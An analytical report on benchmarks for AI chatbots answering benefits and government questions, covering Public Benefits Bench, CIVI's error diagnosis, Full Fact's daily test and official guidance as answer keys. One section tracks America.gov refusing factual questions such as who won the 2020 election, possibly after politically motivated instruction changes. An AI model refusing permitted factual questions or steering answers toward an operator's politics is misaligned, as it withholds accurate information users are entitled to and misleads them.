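Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is the largest test of conversations about benefits. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, built it with support from the Center for Civic Futures, which funds trials of new technology in public services. The benchmark has 459 scenarios about SNAP, covering all 50 states, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. Each scenario has an opening question, background for the rest of the conversation, and a rubric listing the criteria a reliable answer should meet. SNAP policy experts checked the rubrics, which contain 2,931 criteria in total. In one scenario, someone asks whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP eligibility in Indiana. The size of the bonus and how often the employer pays one come up only later in the conversation.

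GPT-5.5 plays the person on SNAP. It sends the opening question, answers the tested model's questions and can ask more of its own. Claude Opus 4.7 judges whether the tested model met each criterion, and the score is the percentage of criteria met. Vals AI reports results for a random 230 of the 459 scenarios, and its tables show that the 12 models in the main study completed all 230.

Each of those models took the test in four settings, with and without web search and with and without a conversation. In version 1.1, the current one, the averages were:

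| | No search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| One question and one answer | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation raised the average score by 24.5 percentage points, while search raised it by only 4.5. The models' rankings also changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third of the 12 models without conversation or search, but tenth with both. Search alone lowered its score from 34.7% to 32.1%. An agency that chose an assistant by testing it on single questions without search could easily pick the wrong one.

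Vals AI has since tested newer models with both aids. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first of 50 models with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6%, six points below Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, compared with 60.9% for the older GPT-5.5. This weakens the case that general progress in AI will fix wrong answers to public-service questions, at least over a period of months.

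General benchmarks would not have predicted this ranking very well either. Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience but four points behind it here. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both an earlier version of AA-Omniscience and the government test by Liu and colleagues, but it ranks 43rd of 50 here. Claude Haiku 4.5's results also differed greatly between two tests of government questions.

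The score is closer to a measure of completeness than of factual accuracy, because a model can fail a criterion by leaving something out even if everything it says is true. But Vals AI concluded from version 1's top score of 71.7% that people "still get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time". Every item counts equally, as in FActScore, although Vals AI says it would like to classify questions by how much is at stake.

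The judge may also make the models look slightly worse than they are. Vals AI compared the judge with SNAP experts on 124 criteria from 20 conversations, and the two agreed on 80.6%. The judge failed 15 criteria that the experts passed, and passed seven that the experts failed. If the same pattern holds across the benchmark, the published scores are several points too low. However, the sample is small, and all 20 conversations came from one tested model.

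Response time also limits how far the scores apply to real users. Claude Opus 5 takes about 30 minutes of working time on each scenario and Opus 5.5 takes 80, and few people would wait that long in a chat window. Gemini 3.8 Flash takes just over three minutes and meets 65.3% of the criteria.

### Which questions go wrong

According to the SNAP experts who worked with Vals AI, models struggle when the answer depends on a local office's procedures, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. Agencies often don't publish these details. The experts also found that models are weak on recent changes in the law and on questions that combine several rules, such as which deductions a self-employed person can claim.

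A 2025 act changed work requirements and immigrants' eligibility. With both aids, models averaged 59.6% on questions about work requirements and 51.7% on questions about citizenship and immigration status. Vals AI suspects that models did better on work requirements because people have written far more about them, which gave models more to learn from. This is plausible, but there were only six questions about immigration.

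The evidence about local procedures is also less clear than the experts' account suggests. In some states, counties or regions run SNAP, which adds another layer of local procedures. If these procedures were the main obstacle, models should do clearly worse in those states, but the median score was 57.9% there and 59.9% in the others. Vals AI suggests that models may have seen more about these states in training, since they include California and New York.

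Vals AI also says that topic predicts difficulty much better than the stage a person has reached, such as applying or renewing. Average scores by topic range from 41.2% for denials to 86.1% for certification periods, the length of time a household gets benefits before it has to renew. Those two figures come from three questions and two questions. Only four topics have at least 20 questions, and their averages are close together:

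| Topic | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit card | 20 | 60.3% |
| Work requirements | 33 | 59.6% |
| Household composition | 22 | 55.1% |
| Income | 43 | 54.8% |

Models had moderate difficulty with all the common topics. The benchmark is too small to show which subjects an agency's chatbot could safely handle. It covers individual states even less well, because a disproportionate share of the scenarios come from California and New York.

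### What does the conversation add?

Vals AI compares a model in conversation to a caseworker, who gets the facts by asking good questions. But in one conversation that Vals AI published in full, a person in Missouri asks how long their remaining SNAP benefits will stay on their card now that they are no longer eligible. The tested model explains that federal rules let a state remove benefits after nine months without activity on the account, or nine months after each deposit even if the person keeps using the card. It can't find out which option Missouri has chosen.

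The model doesn't ask the person anything. The simulated person, played by GPT-5.5, replies with a detailed list of questions, including which option Missouri uses, what counts as activity and how the state will send notice. These questions ask about the right things because the background GPT-5.5 received for the role consists of five notes on what a good answer should include, such as the exact time limit, the notice period and a warning that large balances attract thieves. One note gives the correct rule for Missouri. The background contains no facts about the person's life.

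Real people don't have such a list. If many scenarios use similar notes, the simulated person is steering the tested model towards the points the judge will mark it on. Some of the gain from conversation would then come from the person's unusually good questions, and some from the extra space of a second long reply. One conversation can't show how common this is. In the Indiana scenario, the background seems to be the kind of fact a caseworker would need to ask for.

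The Missouri model's answer met three of its five criteria. It never confirmed that the state removes each deposit after 274 days regardless of use, but it included advice to plan as if that were the rule, so anyone who followed it would have spent the money in time.

The gain from conversation also changed sharply between the benchmark's two versions. The averages that Vals AI published for version 1 were 42.9% with neither aid, 49.5% with search, 50.0% with conversation and 56.3% with both. Those figures include Claude Fable 5, which is missing from the version 1.1 averages. Without it, the same 12 models compare as follows:

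| Setting | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Web search | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Both | 55.0% | 58.4% |

Conversation without search raised scores by 7.6 points in version 1 and 24.5 in version 1.1. Both versions tested the same models, and Vals AI describes the same number of scenarios and criteria, the same simulated person and the same judge for both. Something else about the test must have changed, but Vals AI doesn't say what. It says it retired version 1 because scores had "saturated", which is hard to reconcile with a top score of 71.7%.

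When models had only one question to answer, 11 of the 12 searched the web less in version 1.1 than in version 1. In conversations, all 12 searched more, and GPT-5.5's average rose from about 25 searches to 40. This pattern is consistent with a change that moved details from the opening question to later turns. A stricter rule for marking single answers could also explain the lower scores, but not the change in searches.

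If details were moved out of the first message, the benefit of conversation depends heavily on how much the tester left out. Follow-up is essential after a one-line question, but there is much less to ask when the question already includes the person's income, household and state. The 24.5 points are therefore a poor estimate of what conversation would add for the public. A better estimate would require knowing what people write when they first ask.

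### Where the questions come from

Most benchmarks can't supply that information because their questions don't come from people with real problems. Researchers often have a model write questions from a text that contains the answers, as Majithia and colleagues did to produce 22,066 questions from GOV.UK. This is cheap, and each question comes with a source for its reference answer. But because the model writes each question from the rule, the question is likely to include the facts the rule mentions and use the government's terms.

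Two other benchmarks show how different this can make test questions from ordinary ones. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) used a model to write questions about US counties from local news and Reddit threads and, in line with SimpleQA's rules, kept only those with a single factual answer. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has about 21,000 questions on US and Chinese policy, many of which name the document that contains the answer. One question is when a nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and the Philippines entered into force, but someone who can name the agreement needs little help finding the date.

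Asking members of the public to write questions produces more natural gaps, but the questions can still differ from real queries. Sun and colleagues told their workers which policy to ask about, whereas a bereaved person may never have heard of the Funeral Expenses Payment. The workers also had to list three characteristics of people the policy might affect before writing, which Sun and colleagues found made the questions much more specific. This may be one reason only 803 of the 3,427 questions (23%) have conditional answers. The share among real citizen queries could well be higher.

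| Source of the questions | Example | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| A model working from a text | Majithia and colleagues, Gao and colleagues | Questions use official terms and include the facts that matter |
| Members of the public, for payment | Sun and colleagues | Writers invent a need and already know which policy applies |
| Experts, or scenarios that experts check | Vals AI, the harder questions by Bao and colleagues | Known problems and difficult exceptions are too common |
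| Records of real use | An agency's chat or search logs | People who never reached the service are missing |

Involving experts makes it more likely that the answers are right and that the problems are ones people have. But experts know which facts matter, so they may find it hard to write as someone who doesn't. Experts are also expensive, so researchers end up with too few questions to compare topics or states, as in Public Benefits Bench.

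Only logs of real queries show what people leave out. Experts still have to write reference answers for those queries, and they can't ask the sender of an old query which state they lived in or whether they were married. Logs may also contain names, health problems or immigration details, so an agency may be unable to share them with other researchers. People also write differently depending on the system they are using. Someone may type "funeral help" into a search box but might explain their whole situation to a chatbot.

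Researchers could combine these methods by taking opening questions from logs, removing personal details, and having experts write several sets of missing facts with the correct answer for each. They could then give a model the same question twice, once as the person typed it and once with all the relevant facts included. The difference between the two scores would show how much the missing facts lower the model's score, separately from whether it knows the rule. Sun and colleagues created material for a simpler version of this comparison. They added 325 questions by taking existing ones with conditional answers and writing one of the conditions into the scenario. For example, Ann might mention that the funeral will be in the UK.

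## Official guidance as the answer key

Answers to citizen queries seem easier to check than answers to general knowledge questions, because the government that makes a rule also publishes an explanation of it. A tester can use that explanation as the reference answer and ignore the rest of the web. If a forum post and GOV.UK disagree about who can claim Guardian's Allowance, the tester goes with GOV.UK. For SimpleQA, OpenAI wanted sources from at least two websites for each answer, because no single site is authoritative on general knowledge.

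Several tests and chatbots treat official guidance as the source of correct answers. Majithia and colleagues took their reference answers only from GOV.UK, and the Open Data Institute, where several of them work, wants models to prioritise government sources. GOV.UK Chat draws its answers only from GOV.UK's guidance, which runs to more than 80,000 pages, according to *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides in the UK. Gounder's *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026) quotes America.gov's promise of "simple answers only from official government sources".

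A single official source makes answers easier to mark, and anyone who doubts a mark can check the page. But guidance is only one office's explanation of the law, written on a particular date, so a model can repeat it exactly and still give someone a wrong answer.

### Accuracy, groundedness and completeness

In 1986 Charles Richmond, who received a federal disability pension in the United States, asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing it. The specialist told Richmond he would lose the pension only if he went over the earnings limit two years in a row, and gave him an official form with the same rule. Congress had repealed that rule in 1982. LexPlug's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*, a summary of the later court case, explains that by 1986 people lost the pension if they earned 80% of their old job's pay in any single calendar year. Richmond earned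 too much and lost six months of payments.

Suppose a chatbot had worked from the same form. It could have given any of these answers:

| Answer | True in 1986? | Supported by the form? | Includes the limit in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You lose the pension only if you go over the limit two years running | No | Yes | No |
| You lose the pension if you earn 80% of your old pay in any one year | Yes | No | Yes |
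| You can do some paid work and keep the pension | Yes | Yes | No |

An answer is factually accurate if it is true for the person, place and date in question. Groundedness depends only on the source, so a groundedness test would pass the answer about two years running, which cost Richmond his money, and fail the correct answer about a single year. An answer is complete if it includes every condition, exception and step the person needs. The vague answer about paid work is true and grounded but incomplete, because it leaves out the limit.

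Completeness also depends on how much of an answer people read. LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a £33,000 pension would have to repay their winter heating payment. The reply began with a confident no. That is right if the pension is the person's only income, but anyone whose total taxable income is over £35,000 has to repay, including someone with the same pension and £3,000 a year in rental income. The rest of the reply included a suggestion to check the threshold and a link to the right guidance, so a marker looking for the income condition would probably find it, but LITRG worries about people who stop reading after the first line.

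### Guidance simplifies the law

Two American law professors, Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, studied automated guidance tools across the US federal government from 2019 to 2023. *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025) describes their work and a common feature of official explanations that they call "simplexity", in which the government presents the law as clear and simple without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to remove it.

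In one of their examples, a recent graduate who has just started work at a large company uses the IRS's online Interactive Tax Assistant to find out whether the cost of an MBA would be tax deductible. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, cites this as a case where guidance can be more generous than the law. The graduate might enrol because of the expected deduction and later owe the tax. Simplified guidance can also be too strict. A review of Blank and Osofsky's work in the legal journal Jotwell notes that simplification does not always favour taxpayers and can treat different types of taxpayer unequally.

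A benchmark that takes its reference answers from simplified guidance gives full marks to a model that repeats the simplification. If another model adds a real exception from the statute, a strict judge will mark it as unsupported, just as it would an invented exception. This problem is likely to grow as models improve, because better models will more often add details from the statute and court decisions that the guidance omits.

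There are still good reasons to use the official page as the answer key. On the tax blog Procedurally Taxing, Blank and Osofsky acknowledge that simplexity lets the IRS explain tax in ways the public is more likely to understand. A chatbot that listed every exception would be about as hard to use as the statute. Models can also misread statutes. And people can check an answer much more easily against a short official page than against case law.

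A specialist could instead look for questions where the page and the law lead to different outcomes for the person described, and correct only the reference answers to those questions. In *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (2021), Blank and Osofsky consider having official guidance include warnings and refer to the formal law. Reference answers could include the same warnings, so that a model gets credit for mentioning an exception the page leaves out.

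Without a specialist, it can be hard to tell where an error came from. LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and it said no. But a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax. The chatbot may have misread a correct page or relied on one that didn't cover gifts to relatives. A tester who uses the same pages as the answer key can catch a misreading but could miss a gap in the guidance.

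### Can people rely on a wrong official answer?

Richmond argued that the government should pay him because its own staff had misled him. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, agreed in *Charles Richmond, Petitioner, v. Office of Personnel Management, Respondent* (1988), finding that he would have turned down the extra wages if he had not relied on the out-of-date document. The Supreme Court reversed in *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), holding that the Treasury can pay only what a statute authorises, so bad advice from a government employee could not entitle him to the money.

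The U.S. Supreme Court had ruled similarly in 1984, in *Heckler v. Community Health Services*. A healthcare provider had followed wrong advice from a company acting as the government's agent, and the Court let the government recover the funds. The Court warned that "those who deal with the Government are expected to know the law".

Lawyers call a claim like Richmond's estoppel, an attempt to hold someone to what they said because another person relied on it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 209 Estoppel*, which cites an immigration case, the rule against estopping the government applies whether or not the Treasury would lose money. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which denied Richmond's payments, has since relied on the ruling. In a decision on an annual leave claim, OPM wrote that the government can refuse benefits the law does not permit even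 if an official's mistaken advice misled the claimant.

These cases involved human advisers and paper forms, but a person misled by software is unlikely to do better. Cauble writes that people misled by informal guidance, including automated guidance, have limited ability to seek legal relief.

The chatbots' operators don't offer much protection either. GOV.UK Chat is meant to point people to guidance, not to give advice. LITRG reminds its users that they are still responsible for complying with tax rules, and suggests taking screenshots of the answers. When the Associated Press asked America.gov whether Trump could run for president in 2028, the site correctly explained the constitutional limit of two elections and added, "I am not giving legal advice" (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*).

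People who follow a wrong official answer may therefore have to bear the loss themselves. If an agency announces that 95% of its chatbot's answers match its guidance, the public doesn't know how many are legally correct. Checking every answer against the law would be expensive, but an agency could at least have a lawyer or benefits specialist check the answers where a mistake would make someone lose a home, a visa or several months of income.

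### When the page changes

Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that chatbots gave out-of-date answers about money. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. When asked how to trace a lost pension, ChatGPT recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists.

Answer keys go out of date in the same way. Majithia and colleagues describe their quality checks as a snapshot and expect parts of the dataset to become outdated as policies change. An old answer key lowers every model's score and can also cause the wrong model to rank first.

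Outdated reference answers can make a less accurate system score higher than a more accurate one. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the rules behind 100 of them have changed since researchers wrote the reference answers. A model that learned the old rules and works from memory matches 85% of the reference answers, evenly across changed and unchanged rules. It scores 85%, but 85 of its matching answers are now wrong, so only 765 are correct. A search agent finds the current rules and answers 900 questions correctly, also evenly spread. It scores only 81%, because its 90 correct answers about changed rules don't match the reference answers.

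Dated reference answers can prevent this. For each answer, researchers record the page it came from, the day they copied it and the period when the rule applied. They also save a copy of the page in case the agency edits or deletes it. The marker then uses the answer that was correct on the relevant date, which may be before the test. For example, capital gains rates changed between September and December 2024, so someone who sold shares that September needs the old rates even if they ask about the tax a year later.

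Dates show when an answer has expired, but someone still has to replace it. Scheduled regeneration uses software to revisit each page at set intervals, compare it with the saved copy and have a model rewrite the questions and answers if the page has changed. Testers can plan for annual updates, such as the change to SNAP's income limits each October, but they can't predict when a court ruling or new law will change a rule. A benchmark that regenerates its answers once a year could therefore be wrong for months.

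The dataset by Majithia and colleagues is well suited to regeneration because it records the web address behind each question. The researchers copied 2,781 pages and generated nine pairs of questions and answers from each, so one edited page affects only a few entries. Checking the new answers takes the most work, since the model can introduce errors when it rewrites them. For the original dataset, three people checked a sample of 100 pairs twice, less than half a percent of the total. At five minutes per pair, checking all 22,066 would take one person about 1,840 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

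Regenerating the questions also makes it harder to compare results over time. A model may score higher on the new version because it improved or because the questions became easier, and the two versions of Public Benefits Bench have the same problem. Researchers can compare models on a fixed group of questions whose rules have not changed. But those questions can't show whether a model has learned about recent changes, so researchers need to report those scores separately from scores on the updated questions.

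### Full Fact's daily test

For its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asks leading chatbots the same questions every day to show how their answers change. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (autumn 2026), covers ten weeks of answers to 22 questions, which range from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026), an article on the trade site Disrupts, gives the number of models as five.

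Full Fact's staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria:

| Criterion | What the markers looked for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Claims that readers can verify, no invented facts and a fair account of the evidence |
| Transparency | Good sources, clear limits and uncertainty, and a distinction between fact and opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, and recognition that the model's knowledge may be old |
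| Consistency | Materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on questions that matter to democracy, and no amplification of misinformation |

The results were mixed, though the chatbots answered many questions reliably and accurately. None repeated the central misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that an earlier trial had found dozens of major errors when models assessed false claims. The two tests set different tasks, so the better result doesn't show that chatbots improved.

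The chatbots sometimes gave old figures or policies as current, or failed to account for changes. Several also presented rules that apply in only one part of the UK as applying throughout the UK. The chatbots varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. In a few cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

The errors about the UK's four nations show that a question can have more than one official answer. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland make some of their own rules, so a chatbot can correctly copy an official page about England and still mislead someone in Glasgow. A tester has to know which government's rules apply before choosing a source to check the answer against. General factuality benchmarks would rarely catch this mistake or the outdated figures, since they mostly avoid facts that vary by place or time.

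Asking every day also reveals problems that a single test would miss. If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, a benchmark run only on Monday will miss the error. Over ten weeks, 22 daily questions produce about 1,540 answers from each chatbot, or 7,700 from five. Marking that many by hand on five criteria is a large job, which helps explain why the list of questions is short. A short list is also easier to keep accurate, since a fact checker could recheck all 22 reference answers in a day or two.

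But asking one question 70 times reveals little about how chatbots answer other questions. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong about public services, especially since some are more about public debate than rules or entitlements. Full Fact's results are better evidence that leading chatbots make these errors and that their answers can change from one day to the next. Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year.

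### When no page has the answer

Some answers, such as how a particular SNAP office reschedules a missed interview, aren't on any official page. A model might still answer correctly because it found a former caseworker's forum post. A tester using only official pages would have to mark that answer as unsupported, even if everyone at the office would confirm it.

Leaving out questions with no published answer makes marking easier, but people will ask them anyway. The best reply may be that the procedure varies and the person should telephone the office, though many benchmarks give little or no credit for this. Majithia and colleagues adjusted their prompts so that reference answers would not refer people to other authorities unnecessarily, which kept the answers factual enough to score. A test for a government chatbot could include a group of such questions and give credit only if the model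 names the right office. Mississippi's state government has had a chatbot, MISSI, that helps people find the agency or service that can deal with their problem, according to Jotwell.

Testers would have to recheck these questions too, because an agency may later publish the answer. Until then, a confident reply with an invented procedure is worse than a referral, because the person may follow that procedure and miss the real deadline.

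### America.gov's changing answers

An agency can also influence its own chatbot's answers. On 29 September 2026, the day America.gov opened, reporters asked it about subjects on which official records contradict President Trump, and its answers followed the records. For example, it confirmed that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and cited official data showing that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that its answers were generally evidence-based, even when they contradicted the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

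The chatbot then began refusing some of these questions. Weissert reports that the change started while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, and Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, followed it over the next day and a half:

| Time | Question | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | Have grocery prices fallen sharply? | No, according to official data | Legum |
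| Tuesday, during the launch | The 2020 election | Refused to answer "political questions" | Weissert |
| Tuesday afternoon | Have grocery prices fallen sharply? | Refused | Legum |
| Tuesday evening | Similar questions about Trump's claims | Answered again | Legum |
| Wednesday, about 9:15am | Who won in 2020? | Refused to give "political commentary" | Lotz |
| Wednesday afternoon | Who won in 2020? | Biden | Lotz |

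On Wednesday, one of Lotz's colleagues in New Jersey also got refusals, while another in Arkansas got an answer. Rephrasing the question to ask what federal sources say sometimes changed the result. That day the chatbot also refused to answer a question about fraud in the 2020 election but still said that inflation under Biden had not been the worst on record, The Straits Times reported.

Nobody outside the project has established the cause. David Nesting, a former technology official at the Office of Personnel Management, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question near the model's cutoff for political content might be answered one time and refused the next. Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok both power the site and may treat the same question differently. The site can store answers and reuse them for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation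 Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the chatbot's restrictions might also be steering its answers towards what the president or his party wants.

The first change seems unlikely to be due to chance alone, because the site began refusing questions about the election, Trump's impeachments and his felony convictions during a single event. This suggests that someone had changed its instructions. Stored answers or differences between the two models could explain why some people kept getting replies. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information, and the General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about its restrictions.

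The episode shows how a test can miss a change in a chatbot's behaviour, though it is not evidence of wrong answers about services, because none of these questions was about claiming a benefit or filing a form. A refusal contains no false or unsupported claims, so a score based only on attempted answers would not fall. A tester would also have to report the answer rate, and repeat the test, because a run on Tuesday morning would have found nothing wrong.

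An agency can also rewrite the guidance itself, which is harder to detect. If testers regenerate their answer key from the new page, the key changes along with the chatbot's answers and the score stays the same. Gounder notes that America.gov's health answers cite agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Testers checking those answers for political influence would need medical evidence from outside the agencies and saved copies of the pages to show what had changed.

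Governments have good reason to change their guidance when they change the rules. If Congress raises SNAP's asset limit, the new page is correct because Congress sets the limit. But a government page that says grocery prices fell is wrong if they didn't. The case for official guidance as the only source is therefore strongest for rules that a government sets, and weaker for facts about health, prices or elections, which independent evidence can contradict.

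Official sources may disagree even on matters the government controls. America.gov described the Pentagon as the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order in 2025 aimed at changing the department's name to the Department of War. A tester would have to choose one name or accept both.

### What a match with official guidance should mean

It is reasonable to expect an answer to agree with the guidance in force on the relevant date, from the government whose rules apply to the person, and to include any condition in that guidance that could change the outcome for them. GOV.UK Chat's reply about the heating payment would meet this standard more safely if it opened with the £35,000 limit on total income, since some people will read only the first line.

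A model shouldn't automatically lose marks for mentioning something the page leaves out. If it says that a gift of a house may be taxable and the page doesn't mention this, the marker should send that claim to a specialist. The specialist may confirm it, in which case the reference answer needs correcting, or find that the model made it up. This would cost far less than having lawyers check every answer, because most answers wouldn't need a specialist.

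For a government's own chatbot, someone outside the agency should keep the reference answers and the dated copies of the pages. If the agency controls the guidance, the chatbot and the answer key, the chatbot could get a perfect score while repeating a rule that Congress repealed four years earlier, like the one on Richmond's form.

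## Finding the right official page

A tester writes a question from an official page, but an AI assistant answering a user's question has to find the page itself. For example, if a parent in Australia asks whether a child at secondary school still qualifies for the Child Care Subsidy, the assistant might answer from memory without searching, or search but miss the government page with the rule. It might also retrieve that page among several others and still give an answer that contradicts it, or misread the rule.

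The parent gets a wrong answer in every case, but the remedies differ. If the model never searched, its developer can make it search more readily, but that won't help if the model misread the rule. When a test reports only the share of correct answers, developers and agencies can't tell which problem caused the errors.

### How CIVI tests search agents

CIVI, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, tests search agents on government questions and then looks for the cause of each error. Three experts in public-sector information chose 576 pages from official websites in Canada, the United States and Australia. The pages cover federal, state or provincial, and municipal government, and four subjects: public order and safety, economic affairs, health, and social protection. Each of the 36 combinations of country, level of government and subject has 16 pages. The experts left out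 landing pages and kept pages that a resident might need for a real task.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three to ten questions from each page, with eight options per question and quotations to support the correct ones. Software discarded any question whose quotations did not appear on the page. People then checked the remaining 4,354 and kept 4,097.

One question asks how an individual can get a national criminal history check in Australia. The two correct options are applying through an accredited body and applying through a police agency, and a model must choose both and nothing else. The eight options allow 255 possible selections, so guessing rarely works. But a model that chooses only the police agency gets no credit, even though a person who followed that advice would still get the check. CIVI's error rates therefore include some answers that would have done no harm.

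Each of the ten models could send up to three rounds of queries to one search service, Exa, and retrieve up to ten pages.

| Model | Correct answers | Searched on federal questions | Searched on local questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | 41.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 40.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 68.5% | 19.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 99% or more | 99% or more |
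| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 5.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.2% | 9.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.2% | 41.7% | 91.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 55.3% | 57.2% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 99% or more | 99% or more |

Five people with a search engine answered 150 of the questions and got 92.7% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.3% of the same questions right. The gap is too large for the small sample to explain, but the five were volunteers from the researchers' networks and may search better than most people. Their score suggests that a careful person can find nearly all of these answers online.

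Average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones, even though the models that searched selectively searched far more often for local questions. Overall search rates ranged from 13.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to over 99%. Liu and colleagues suggest that models search more for local rules because those rules appear less in their training text. Gao and colleagues say that search engines rarely index small local sources fully and that municipal reports and neighbourhood statistics come in inconsistent formats, so searching may not make up the difference.

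In a test on US counties, web search raised Gemini's accuracy by 13.6% but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT models by 11.4%. The result shows that adding search can make answers worse, but it is weak evidence of how today's assistants handle a question on parking permits, because the test questions also cover local culture and census figures, and the models date from 2025.

### Does searching help?

Liu and colleagues gave all ten models the same questions in three ways:

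| Method | What happens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The model answers from memory | About 51% |
| RAG with a single retrieval | Software searches for the exact wording of the question and gives the model the top three results | About 52% |
| Search agent | The model decides whether to search, writes its own queries and can try again | About 61% |

The search agents scored about 10 points higher than closed-book models, while a single retrieval added less than one point. The likely reason is that a search agent can correct a poor first search. If its first query returns pages about another province, it can add the right province's name and search again. With a single retrieval, the model has to use whatever the first search returned. The result does not apply directly to GOV.UK Chat, which has only one website to search.

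The effect of search varied widely between models. Mistral Large 3 rose from 32.0% to 55.3%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already much more accurate, rose only from 73.2% to 78.3%. Gemini 3 Flash did worse with the search tool (62.4%) than without it (66.5%). Bad search results can't be the whole explanation, because the model scored only 62.8% on questions where it had the tool but didn't use it. Having the tool available seems to have changed how it answered, though the study doesn't establish why. Web search also brought only a modest average gain in Public Benefits Bench.

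Most models tended to skip searching on questions that were easier to answer from memory. GPT-5.4 scored 68.4% on the questions it chose to answer from memory, compared with 60.4% when it had to answer every question that way. It was still wrong on nearly a third of the questions it answered by choice without searching. On the questions it did search for, which were probably harder, its accuracy works out at about 75%.

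Searching for every question does not guarantee correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on almost every question, but none answered more than 63.1% of the questions correctly.

### Tracing each error to its cause

Liu and colleagues call their diagnostic procedure ARISE. It takes each wrong answer through these steps:

1. Turn search off, give the same model the official page behind the question, and ask again. If the answer is still wrong, record a comprehension failure and stop.
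2. If the answer is now right, open the saved record of the original attempt. If the model did not search, record a search bypass.
3. If the model searched but the official page was not among the pages it retrieved, record a retrieval failure.
4. If the model did retrieve the page, record a grounding failure. It had the page and could understand it, but still gave a wrong answer.

Every wrong answer gets exactly one label, and the order of the steps determines which one. If a model neither searched nor understood the page, its error counts only as a comprehension failure.

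Averaged across the ten models, search bypass accounted for 34.5% of failures and retrieval failure for 37.6%, so in 72.1% of failures the model answered without the page it needed. That share ranged from 48.9% for DeepSeek V3.2, which nearly always searched, to 92.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, which rarely did. Most of the remaining failures were grounding failures, which may happen because other pages in the results distract the model or because it relies on its memory instead of the retrieved text.

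Comprehension failures were rare, making up 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's failed questions according to Liu and colleagues. These figures may instead be percentages of all questions, because the chart draws each model's bar to the length of its overall error rate, and the paper's appendix has no table of counts to check them against. Even then, comprehension would account for only about a tenth of failures, far less than failures to search or to find the page.

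The paper's example of a comprehension failure is a question about the Child Care Subsidy. According to the official page, a child at secondary school must need supervision and be either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 had this page and repeated both age rules correctly, but then selected "aged 13–18 years and needs supervision" and did not select "13 years of age or under". A parent reading its explanation would have found the right rule next to a wrong summary. Some comprehension failures may therefore come from trouble with the multiple-choice format.

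### How far to trust the diagnosis

ARISE attributes 34.5% of errors to search bypass, meaning the model did not search but would have answered correctly if given the right page. Always searching might not eliminate all of these errors, because the models that always searched often missed the right page.

Retrieval failure has a similar problem, because ARISE checks for one particular web address, and governments often explain the same rule on several pages. If a model found the rule on another official page and misread it, ARISE would still record a retrieval failure as long as the model could answer from the original page. So some of the 37.6% are probably reading errors.

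CIVI also makes reading easier than it is in practice. A model wrote each question from a single page of about 1,000 words that contains the answer. Someone who is self-employed, has just moved to another state and wants to keep their benefits may need rules from three or four pages and have to understand how they interact. Misreading could cause a larger share of errors on such questions than on CIVI's.

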